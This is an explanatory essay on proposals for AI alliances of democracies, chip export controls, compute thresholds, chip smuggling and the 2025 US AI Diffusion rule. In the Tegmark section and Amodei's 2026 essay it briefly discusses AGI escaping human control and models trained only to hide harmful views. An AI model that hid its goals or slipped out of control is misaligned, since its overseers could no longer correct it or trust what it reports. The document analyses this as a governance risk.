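*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposed an agreement whose members would make three commitments, covering regulation, sharing and exclusion. Cullen O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wanted the United States and its democratic allies to establish the agreement while they still led in AI.

Governments would regulate frontier AI at home by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing and having new models tested for dangerous abilities before release. The agreement would not cover models without such abilities, and each country could treat those as it liked.

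Members would also share the benefits of AI, with the countries that gain most paying for programs elsewhere, especially in the poorer countries of the Global South. O'Keefe's list included subsidized access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, and cash. He wanted the recipients to help design the programs. He warned that a country might take the chips or a copy of a model and then leave the agreement.

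Finally, members would keep high-risk AI from nonmembers. They would guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, coordinate export controls on chips, and perhaps build usage limits into the chips. O'Keefe thought the agreement could at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

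An international body would write the standards, and members would put them into national law. The body's experts and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software. O'Keefe considered this a serious threat because the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and TSMC alone made about 90 percent of advanced AI chips.

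The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. In both plans, countries accept oversight in return for help with a technology, and the overseers control a scarce material needed for its dangerous uses.

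O'Keefe called the comparison imperfect. AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so an excluded country would lose more. Nuclear inspectors also needed decades to develop their methods, and nobody knows how well chip monitoring would work against a state determined to evade it. The biggest difference may be membership. Eisenhower said the Soviet Union had to take part, and it became a founding member of the IAEA, whereas O'Keefe would start with American allies and left China's membership open. The nuclear precedent also supports the warning about sharing, since India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

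### Belfield's four institutions

Two months after O'Keefe's proposal, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The paper described four institutions that could grow out of existing ones. Belfield expected their development to take years or decades.

The process would begin with national regulation. Companies would notify their government before a training run above about 10^26 FLOP, and might eventually need its approval, as they do for rocket launches. An International AI Agency, developed from the network of AI safety institutes, would then turn the national rules into common standards. The agency would monitor companies and data centers directly, unlike Trager and colleagues' organization.

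Belfield modeled the Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would not sell large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards, just as parties to the NPT may not export nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. A registry would record who owned each chip, and auditors would make random checks. Belfield thought the registry could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Later chips could reveal their location to a server that sends a coded challenge and times the answer, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip far away. Stockpiling chips before breaking the rules would not help a country for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

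The last institution Belfield proposed was a joint project of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies to train frontier models. A training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100s, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, so Belfield expected even the richest companies to struggle with the cost. The project would buy the newest chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them. Once it had trained its model, it would pass the chips on to companies. Allies would use the model online or through licensed companies at home.

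Belfield compared the project to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and get limited access to the technology. The computers would be in the United States, and the US government would probably make the final decisions, though allies could object or leave. Belfield ranked the project against its two alternatives, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Company projects | One country's project | US and allied project |
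|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgments. Several of the favorable ranks depend on allies having real influence, since China would see a project that the US government controls in practice much as it would see an American one. A month later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a strategy that uses similar methods.

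### Why chips make the rule enforceable

Suppose the members of such an agreement forbid unlicensed training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 percent of its top speed. A developer with 25,000 of them gets 10^19 operations a second and needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold.

A training run on 25,000 chips is hard to hide. By Belfield's figures, Meta trained Llama 3 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, in a data center that used 27 megawatts. At the same power per chip, 25,000 chips would use about 42 megawatts. The developer would also have to get the chips from Nvidia or one of its customers, and members could require both to report their sales. With 1,000 chips, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues proposed to start licensing data centers, the run would take almost eight years.

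The calculation depends heavily on where governments set the threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals for international agreements mostly had thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, lower than those in national laws. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the example Trager and colleagues gave, takes 250 H100s about 116 days. A single H100 can do 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, and no government could keep track of everyone who buys one chip. A low threshold covers more potentially dangerous models, but withholding chips does little to enforce it.

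### Cheaper training, smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Belfield assumed that better models would continue to need more compute, and acknowledged that big efficiency gains would weaken the case for all four institutions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to match the example's model in the same 116 days.

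| Yearly fall in compute needed | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25,000 | 8,300 | 2,800 | 930 |
| 60 times | 25,000 | 420 | 7 | 1 |

The cluster shrinks to 1,000 chips in just under three years on the slow estimate and in about nine months on the fast one. Governments can lower the threshold, and Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals generally provide for this. But each cut brings more companies and smaller data centers under the rules. Barnett, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

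Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run. Reasoning models do better when they compute for longer before answering, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a way around training thresholds, which do not count that computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways, such as training a small model on the answers of a stronger one, or adapting an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original.

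A chip rule still limits some of this risk. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it computes for a very long time, users may need a large data center, which governments would already be monitoring. Copying is harder to control. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so a country that cannot buy 25,000 chips might still download an open model or steal a closed one.

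Smugglers have moved far more than 25,000 chips. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power). The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI compute and enough for 26 clusters like the one in the example. These figures come from models that extrapolate from known cases, but indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

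China's own chips matter less so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip, more than twice as fast as an H100, so even 62,000 would be enough for about five of the example's clusters.

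This leaves China with much less compute than the United States but far more than one large training run requires. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million worldwide.

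Withholding chips therefore cannot stop China from training a model with 10^26 FLOP. It can keep China behind, and more efficient training methods do not by themselves close the gap, because American companies can use them on more chips. That lead is valuable to a government that wants to win a race but less useful for preventing catastrophes, because a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world. The bargain would have more influence on countries that have neither a chip industry nor China's access to smuggled chips.

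### Objections and replies

Countries that jointly withhold chips from a rival may provoke the race they want to prevent. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the American controls have already pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and more efficient methods. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* replies that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, because it knows that Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Huawei's low output suggests that China is progressing slowly, at least in chips.

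Belfield answered that the existing controls already gave China a reason to smuggle chips and build its own, and that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer a way to get those controls relaxed. He also argued that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project than from an American one, because it would be hard to secretly win allies and companies over to such an attack. The project could also share some of its risk assessments and test results with China, and with a clear lead, its members would feel less pressure to neglect safety.

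The offer to China is weaker than it sounds. Belfield thought that the International AI Agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, and that the joint project would continue to keep China from competing at the frontier. China could not regain access to chips by following the agency's rules if it could not join. O'Keefe came closer to addressing this problem, writing that if China built its own chip industry, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China could join, though by then the members would have less to offer it.

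The members might also exempt themselves from the rules. O'Keefe acknowledged that governments may go easy on their leading companies for the sake of national security, and will find it harder to regulate AI that they develop themselves. Trager and colleagues had left military and intelligence systems out of their plan from the start, hoping that civilian rules would be a useful testing ground. Scholefield and colleagues wanted their proposed treaty to cover military AI where possible, and rejected the exemptions that some other plans give to a joint international lab.

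The United States would be the hardest member to discipline, because it designs most of the chips and could hardly be cut off from them. O'Keefe suggested procedures to restrain the most powerful members but did not say what they would be. Belfield pointed out that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply things the United States needs, and that allies could threaten to start their own project. He doubted the East Asian allies would go through with it, since they rely on American protection against China.

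The remaining difficulty is giving states outside the agreement a reason to comply. A country with no plans to train frontier models loses little if it cannot buy 25,000 chips. Trager and colleagues proposed threatening its exports as well, a threat that matters to any country that sells products containing AI. O'Keefe relied on benefit-sharing, but admitted that nobody yet knew what an attractive program would look like or whether rich countries would pay for it. Ho and colleagues had already cautioned that access to models would do little for countries without the infrastructure and training to use them.

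The threat is strongest against countries that want many chips and cannot make them. Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and expected them to resent the limits. He also expected critics to object, as they do to the NPT, that the chips agreement divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. He replied that the controls already affected the whole world and would remain for the foreseeable future, so the realistic alternative to the agreement was restrictions that countries could not escape by adopting safety rules.

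## AI company leaders call for a coalition of democracies, 2024

Between June and November 2024, the idea of a coalition of democracies spread from policy researchers to the companies that build frontier models. A former OpenAI researcher, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and then OpenAI itself each published a plan. Their plans had much in common with those O'Keefe and Belfield wrote in the same months. But O'Keefe and Belfield wanted to use chips mainly to get countries to adopt safety rules, while the people from the companies mainly wanted democracies to stay ahead of China.

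Some of these leaders were thinking of AI much stronger than the models of 2024. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, and superintelligence would do it far better. Since AGI could do AI research, it might soon lead to superintelligence, and a country slightly ahead at the start could end up far ahead.

### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

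Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about security, according to Aalborg University. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays.

The essay *The Free World Must Prevail* argued that superintelligence would do decades of military research in a few years, so even a short lead would be decisive. Its example was the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led forces had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. They lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

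Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to be about two years ahead of China, partly for safety. A country with that lead could pause for six months to make sure it can control its AI and still be a year and a half ahead, whereas a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. He did not expect the lead to last by itself. Chinese factories could already make chips of the A100's generation, China had added about as much electricity generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total, and Chinese spies could steal the newest methods from poorly guarded American companies.

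Aschenbrenner described the remedy in another essay, *The Project*. The AI companies, the cloud providers and the US government would form something like a joint venture, in which the government would work with the companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the largest data centers would all be in the United States. He thought this would happen between late 2026 and 2028 whether or not anyone prepared for it.

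Aschenbrenner proposed that only close allies help to develop superintelligence. He named Britain, where Google DeepMind is based; Japan and South Korea, for their part in the chip supply chain; and NATO members and other democracies, for their industry. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner hoped that allies would act as a check on American power, but the agreement is a poor precedent for that, because in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

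A wider group of countries, including nondemocratic ones, would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. Once China's leaders could see that the United States was going to win, the Americans would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would offer to share the benefits, partly to keep Beijing from sabotaging the project in desperation.

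Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty before that point "fanciful". He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who secretly built more gained little. But if a few months' lead in AGI is decisive, a cheater could gain everything, and each side would fear that the other was about to cheat.

He no longer worked for an AI company, but he had a financial interest in AGI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, and Aalborg University puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion. The fund would profit if other investors came to share his expectations. His plan was less convenient for the AI companies, because their researchers would have had to accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring.

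*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that by presenting superintelligence as a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner made governments more likely to start the dangerous race he described. This criticism is fair, because he told Americans to assume that Beijing would make an all-out effort to build AGI but did not show that it was making one.

### Altman's four tasks

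In a Washington Post article published on July 25, 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to cement and expand their power. He wrote that there was "no third option". In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he said the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win and that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

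Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, lists the four tasks Altman set for a US-led coalition. The coalition would protect its AI from theft, build many more data centers and power plants, and agree on a "commercial diplomacy" policy with rules for AI exports and foreign investment. It would also find new ways for the world to set norms for AI. One of Altman's models for this was ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet domain names. Another was a fund that countries could use to pay for computing power if they accepted democratic rules for AI.

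Altman did not list the coalition's members or say how a country would qualify. He wanted to keep talking with China about norms but did not offer a bargain like Aschenbrenner's, in which China would give up the race in exchange for benefits.

OpenAI stood to gain a great deal, since it needed far more computing power than it had. In *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, Lockwood quotes Altman's wish for public-private partnerships to supply American firms with computing power. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman was presenting AI as a national champion to win subsidies, as every emerging technology sector does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but did not mention the people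 whose work OpenAI had used without permission.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for safety laws, called the safety part of the article "vaporware", meaning software that a company announces but never delivers. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that Altman wanted investments that would help his business and no immediate regulation. Altman's list supports this reading. Security measures would have cost OpenAI money and export rules might have reduced its sales, but none of the four tasks would have limited what the company could build.

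### Amodei's entente strategy

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the best-known version of the idea in October 2024. Most of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good that AI could do in medicine and poor countries. It assumes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and would run in millions of copies. The section on peace proposes an "entente strategy", a name Amodei took from a then-forthcoming paper by RAND, a research institute that advises the US government.

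1. Whoever has powerful AI first will have a large military and economic advantage.
2. AI does not favor democracy by nature. It makes propaganda and surveillance more effective, so democracies have to make sure they get it first.
3. More compute produces more capable AI, and democracies control the supply of advanced chips. A coalition of democracies can therefore take the lead by building quickly and by keeping chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries.
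4. The lead gives the coalition military superiority (the stick) and benefits that it can share (the carrot).
5. Countries get the benefits if they support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As more of them do so, the adversaries become isolated.
6. Eventually even the strongest adversary is better off giving up the competition, taking the benefits and not having to fight a superior opponent.

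Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He called the strategy his current guess and expected it to be very difficult.

Amodei, like O'Keefe, compared the sharing of benefits to Atoms for Peace. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would give countries chips in return for regulating frontier AI, while Amodei would share benefits with countries that supported the coalition's political aims. An authoritarian government might find supporting those aims much harder than testing models.

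The third step depends on chips remaining scarce, and cheaper training methods and smuggling both work against that. The last step requires China's leaders to accept a bargain, but Amodei also hoped that the coalition's AI would help citizens of autocracies remove their rulers by bringing in uncensored information and giving each dissident the equivalent of an expert in toppling dictators. Aschenbrenner's offer was more plausible because he promised China noninterference.

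The strategy suited Anthropic, which was already building quickly. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors and cost it little, because it does not sell chips. OpenAI and Anthropic continue to differ in emphasis. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* describes Altman as still warning of a contest between democracies and authoritarians, while Anthropic presses for tighter export controls on chips.

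### OpenAI's North American Compact

On November 13, 2024, eight days after the US presidential election, OpenAI (2024) published its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*, a plan to build data centers and their power supply faster than China. Four of the five proposals were domestic. States would speed up permits in special economic zones, Congress would pass a law to expand power lines and gas pipelines, the government would promise to buy energy from privately financed projects, and the Navy would share its experience with small nuclear reactors.

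The fifth proposal was a "North American Compact for AI", which would make it easier for capital, supplies and skilled workers to move among its members. Despite its name, it was for "the countries of the Western Hemisphere", which include Brazil, Argentina, Cuba and Venezuela. OpenAI did not say whether every country in the region could join. The compact might later grow into a worldwide network of American allies and partners. OpenAI gave the example of a council with the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf countries that would build data centers with safeguards for the technology. The members would form an economic bloc large enough to compete with China's AI infrastructure alliances.

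The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies and would not have qualified under any 5G-era proposal that had a membership test. OpenAI still wrote of "AI shaped by democratic values", but the bloc was defined by investment as much as by democracy. The Gulf states had money and energy, and OpenAI estimated that American-backed projects could attract $175 billion sitting in global funds that might otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had warned against building the largest data centers in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

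The blueprint contained no offer to China. Other countries would get data centers and access to AI, and OpenAI would get cheaper capital, faster permits and more electricity. The government's promise to buy energy would also have moved some of the financial risk from investors to taxpayers. In 2025 the company turned the foreign part of the plan into a separate program, OpenAI for Countries.

### Tegmark's suicide race

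Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, answered Amodei within the month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that the entente strategy would harm the United States even if American security were the only concern.

If the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety to win. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called the race to AGI a "suicide race" because no one can control AGI, and everyone would lose no matter which country's AGI escaped control first.

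This argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it, which Tegmark thought very likely. Forecasts of AGI had moved from decades away to a few years, while research on control had gone more slowly than many had expected. Companies mostly trained their models not to say harmful things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The first AGI would probably combine a language model with other software, and researchers had hardly begun to study how to control such combinations. He did not believe companies that hinted at a secret solution, because a company with a real one should want its competitors to have it too, in case one of them won the race.

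Tegmark proposed that countries develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. He thought it could deliver nearly everything people wanted from AI, from new medicines to safer roads. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and developers would have to show with numbers that their systems were safe. Regulators already require jet engines to have a failure risk below 0.0001 percent per hour. Companies could not deploy AGI without a comparable guarantee, and the rules would also restrict its development.

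The plan addresses Aschenbrenner's point about cheating by starting with national bans on AGI instead of a treaty. If AGI would destroy whoever built it, a government has its own reasons to ban it and gains nothing by building it secretly. Once the United States and China had each banned it, they could press other countries to do the same.

### Replies to Tegmark

Several readers disputed Tegmark's essay on LessWrong, the forum for discussing AI and reasoning where it appeared. One of them, Noosphere89, thought the real disagreement was about which of two disasters was more likely. Noosphere89 estimated that Amodei saw a 5 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe from AI but probably a 50 to 75 percent chance of permanent authoritarian rule if no one acted to prevent it. Tegmark replied that even someone with those beliefs should not build a system without a convincing plan for controlling it.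 He argued that the United States and China could both keep improving controllable AI, and that nuclear weapons would still deter each from attacking the other.

Another reader asked what the United States should do if China clearly meant to build AGI as fast as possible. This is the hardest case for Tegmark, because American restraint would not prevent the disaster if China built an uncontrollable AGI anyway. China might well do so if its leaders wrongly believed they could control it.

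A simple calculation shows how much the choice between racing and restraint depends on these beliefs. Suppose the democracies win a race with probability w, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability p. The race then ends well for them with probability w × (1 − p). Suppose also that restraint ends well if China holds back too and badly if it does not. Racing is better only if w × (1 − p) is higher than the chance that China holds back. The table shows how high that chance must be for restraint to be as good as racing.

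| Chance that the winner loses control | If democracies have an 80% chance of winning | If they have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 47.5% |
| 25% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8% | 5% |

Someone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 5 percent should race unless China is quite likely to cooperate, while someone who puts it at 90 percent should choose restraint even if there is only a small chance that China will cooperate. This calculation treats loss of control and a Chinese victory as equally bad. Tegmark considers loss of control worse, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

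The two probabilities also affect each other. Aschenbrenner's best argument was that a long lead leaves time for safety work, which lowers the risk of losing control. Tegmark expected that trying to gain a lead would make China race harder, which would shorten the lead and raise the risk. China's small share of the world's AI compute supports Aschenbrenner's argument, though he also warned that China could catch up by stealing a finished model.

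Readers also found tool AI too vague. One wrote that since Tegmark defined it as AI that people can control, his advice amounted to building AI safely. Another noted that a harmless assistant could write the code for a dangerous system if a user asked. Tegmark answered that the standards would have to ban such unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. A third doubted that anyone could give firm numerical guarantees even for o1-preview, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and asked whether the West should then abandon that line of development. Tegmark had challenged his critics to produce plans for keeping powerful AI under control, and the same reader pointed to published ones, but these were outlines without the numerical guarantees Tegmark wanted.

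In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the risk of losing control of AI real but rejected the claim that theory alone shows it to be inevitable, or even probable. In his experience, models pick up many humanlike motives from their training and do not pursue a single goal above all else, so neat theories about their behavior often turn out wrong. That unpredictability is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of doom, but it is little help to a developer who must guarantee that a system is safe.

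### Abuse of AI by democracies

Both Amodei and Aschenbrenner wanted democracies to have overwhelming military power, but a democracy could misuse that power too. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 essay in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*, argues that Amodei confused "autocratic" with "aggressive". It argues that how a government treats its own citizens does not show whether it threatens other countries, and that the United States, with its long record of wars and overthrown governments, is more dangerous abroad than China. The essay also notes that the original Entente was one of the two alliance blocs that went to war in 1914, and that rivals tend to see even defensive weapons as a threat. It adds that an arms race would be very profitable for Anthropic.

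The distinction between repression and aggression is sound, and it weakens the case for choosing coalition members by their form of government alone. The comparison with China is less convincing because it leaves out Taiwan. A country's past conduct is also a weak guide to how it would use an advantage no country has ever had, and that applies to the United States as much as to China.

Aschenbrenner had trusted the American constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these had long restrained the government. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was less sure of such checks. He pointed out that repression has always needed many people, some of whom refuse, and that AI could do the work with very few. Among the actors that worried him, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second. Nondemocratic countries with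 large data centers came third because their governments could seize the machines and the AI running on them, which is a risk of the kind of Gulf expansion OpenAI had suggested. He ranked AI companies, including his own, fourth.

Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He completely ruled out mass propaganda and mass surveillance of a country's own citizens. He thought existing law might not be enough to prevent such surveillance, because the US Constitution probably allows the government to record every conversation in public places, and AI could use the recordings to infer each citizen's loyalties. He therefore supported new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

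Amodei found it harder to set limits on fully autonomous weapons, which could help defend a country like Ukraine or Taiwan but would also let a handful of people command an army of drones. He suggested oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also wanted an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and thought some of them should count as crimes against humanity.

These limits would depend on legislatures and courts acting before a government had the tools to get around them. Amodei wrote that some safeguards were already eroding in some democracies. He still wanted the United States and its allies to achieve "predominance in powerful AI", because he saw no other way to resist autocracies. He also opposed selling China any chips, chipmaking tools or data centers. His five defenses against the seizure of power left out the 2024 offer to share AI's benefits with countries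 that supported the coalition.

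## The US rule that ranked countries by access to AI chips, 2025

Three months after Amodei's essay on the entente strategy, the US government tried something similar through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Under the rule, close allies would get advanced chips almost freely, most other countries would get a limited number, and China would still get none. It was the first attempt to write something like an AI alliance into binding export law. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13.

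### Three groups of countries

Earlier chip controls applied to China and, from 2023, to some other countries that might pass chips on. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that varied by country.

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The exemption depended on a company's headquarters as well as its location, so the Berlin branch of a Polish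 company did not qualify.

Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, were at the other end of the ranking. BIS left the strict rules for them unchanged.

All other countries, well over a hundred, formed the middle group. It included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

BIS wanted a worldwide license requirement because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also wanted companies to build the largest clusters of chips in places where theft and resale were unlikely, and it wanted time to study the dangers of each generation of models before the technology spread.

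### How many chips a country could import

BIS stated the limits in total processing performance, the measure it had used for the threshold of 4,800 in the 2022 controls. An H100 scores about 15,824, which is its speed on 16-bit numbers, about 989 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 16. From 2025 through 2027, each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined score of 790 million under individual licenses, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The same limit allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are more than twice as fast.

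Polish buyers would have had to share those 50,000 chips. BIS would normally have approved licenses until the country reached its limit, and then refused them. Chips could also have reached Poland in several other ways.

| Route | Limit in H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | 1,700 per buyer per year | The buyer certifies its total for the year |
| Individual licenses | 50,000 for the country through 2027 | A firm purchase order |
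| Individual licenses after government assurances | Up to 100,000 for the country through 2027 | Poland promises the United States to protect the chips |
| A Polish company that BIS has approved | 100,000 per company by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026, 320,000 in 2027 | A security review and an arrangement between the two governments |
| An approved company from the first group building in Poland | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power | A security review |

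Only individually licensed chips counted toward the national limit, so imports under the exemption for small orders could have exceeded it. Thirty buyers using the full exemption for one year could have imported 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country's licensed total for three years. BIS barred distributors and subsidiaries of Chinese companies from using the exemption, but a smuggler could have set up several small firms with no visible Chinese owner.

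In September 2024, Elon Musk's xAI started up a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 H100s. Poland's basic limit for three years was half that number. An approved Polish company could have matched the Memphis site by the end of 2025, about a year after it opened. BIS intended this delay, and set the limits for approved companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the number of chips it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. The table therefore implies that BIS expected the leading American data centers to have about 270,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

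A country under the basic limit could still have trained a large model. At the speed assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. But a developer would have needed all of the country's licensed chips in one place, leaving none for universities, hospitals and other companies.

### Data centers abroad

Companies from the first group could apply to BIS once for permission to build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, while companies from the middle group needed a separate approval for each country.

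A company with the broader approval could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first group, and at most 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with 500,000 H100s, for example, had to keep at least 250,000 at home and could send up to 125,000 to middle-group countries, with no more than 35,000 in any one of them. The requirement to keep half at home also limited what close allies could host, so the rule did not treat all first-group countries equally.

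Approved companies also had to accept conditions that BIS listed in a supplement to the rule. Outside auditors would check each data center's security every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Companies had to keep advanced Chinese chips and Huawei equipment out of their supply chains, screen staff for ties to China, and report the location of their chips twice a year. If a company broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its approval worldwide.

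These conditions went well beyond what the 5G-era proposals had asked of telecom suppliers. They were also quite different from the bargain O'Keefe and Belfield had proposed a year earlier. The rule would have let a country get more chips by protecting them from China, but not by requiring its developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

### The control on weights

BIS also put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models for the first time. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Without trained weights, a model produces gibberish. Someone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model without its developer, and can more easily remove safeguards such as those against helping to design a weapon. The weights are also as easy to copy as any other large file.

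The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS would normally refuse to license exports of these weights to companies from outside the first group. Companies from the first group could store the weights in most of the world if they met the security conditions. The control also applied to closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Outside China, practically all foreign closed models of that scale were trained on such chips.

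BIS exempted models with published weights. It knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for the time being their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal them. The second exemption was sensible, but it let foreign developers undo part of the control. If a Chinese company published a very strong model, every weaker American model would become exempt.

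People in the middle group of countries could still use the newest American models over the internet, since BIS put no new limits on online access. But their companies would rarely be able to hold a copy of those models.

### Whether it was an alliance of democracies

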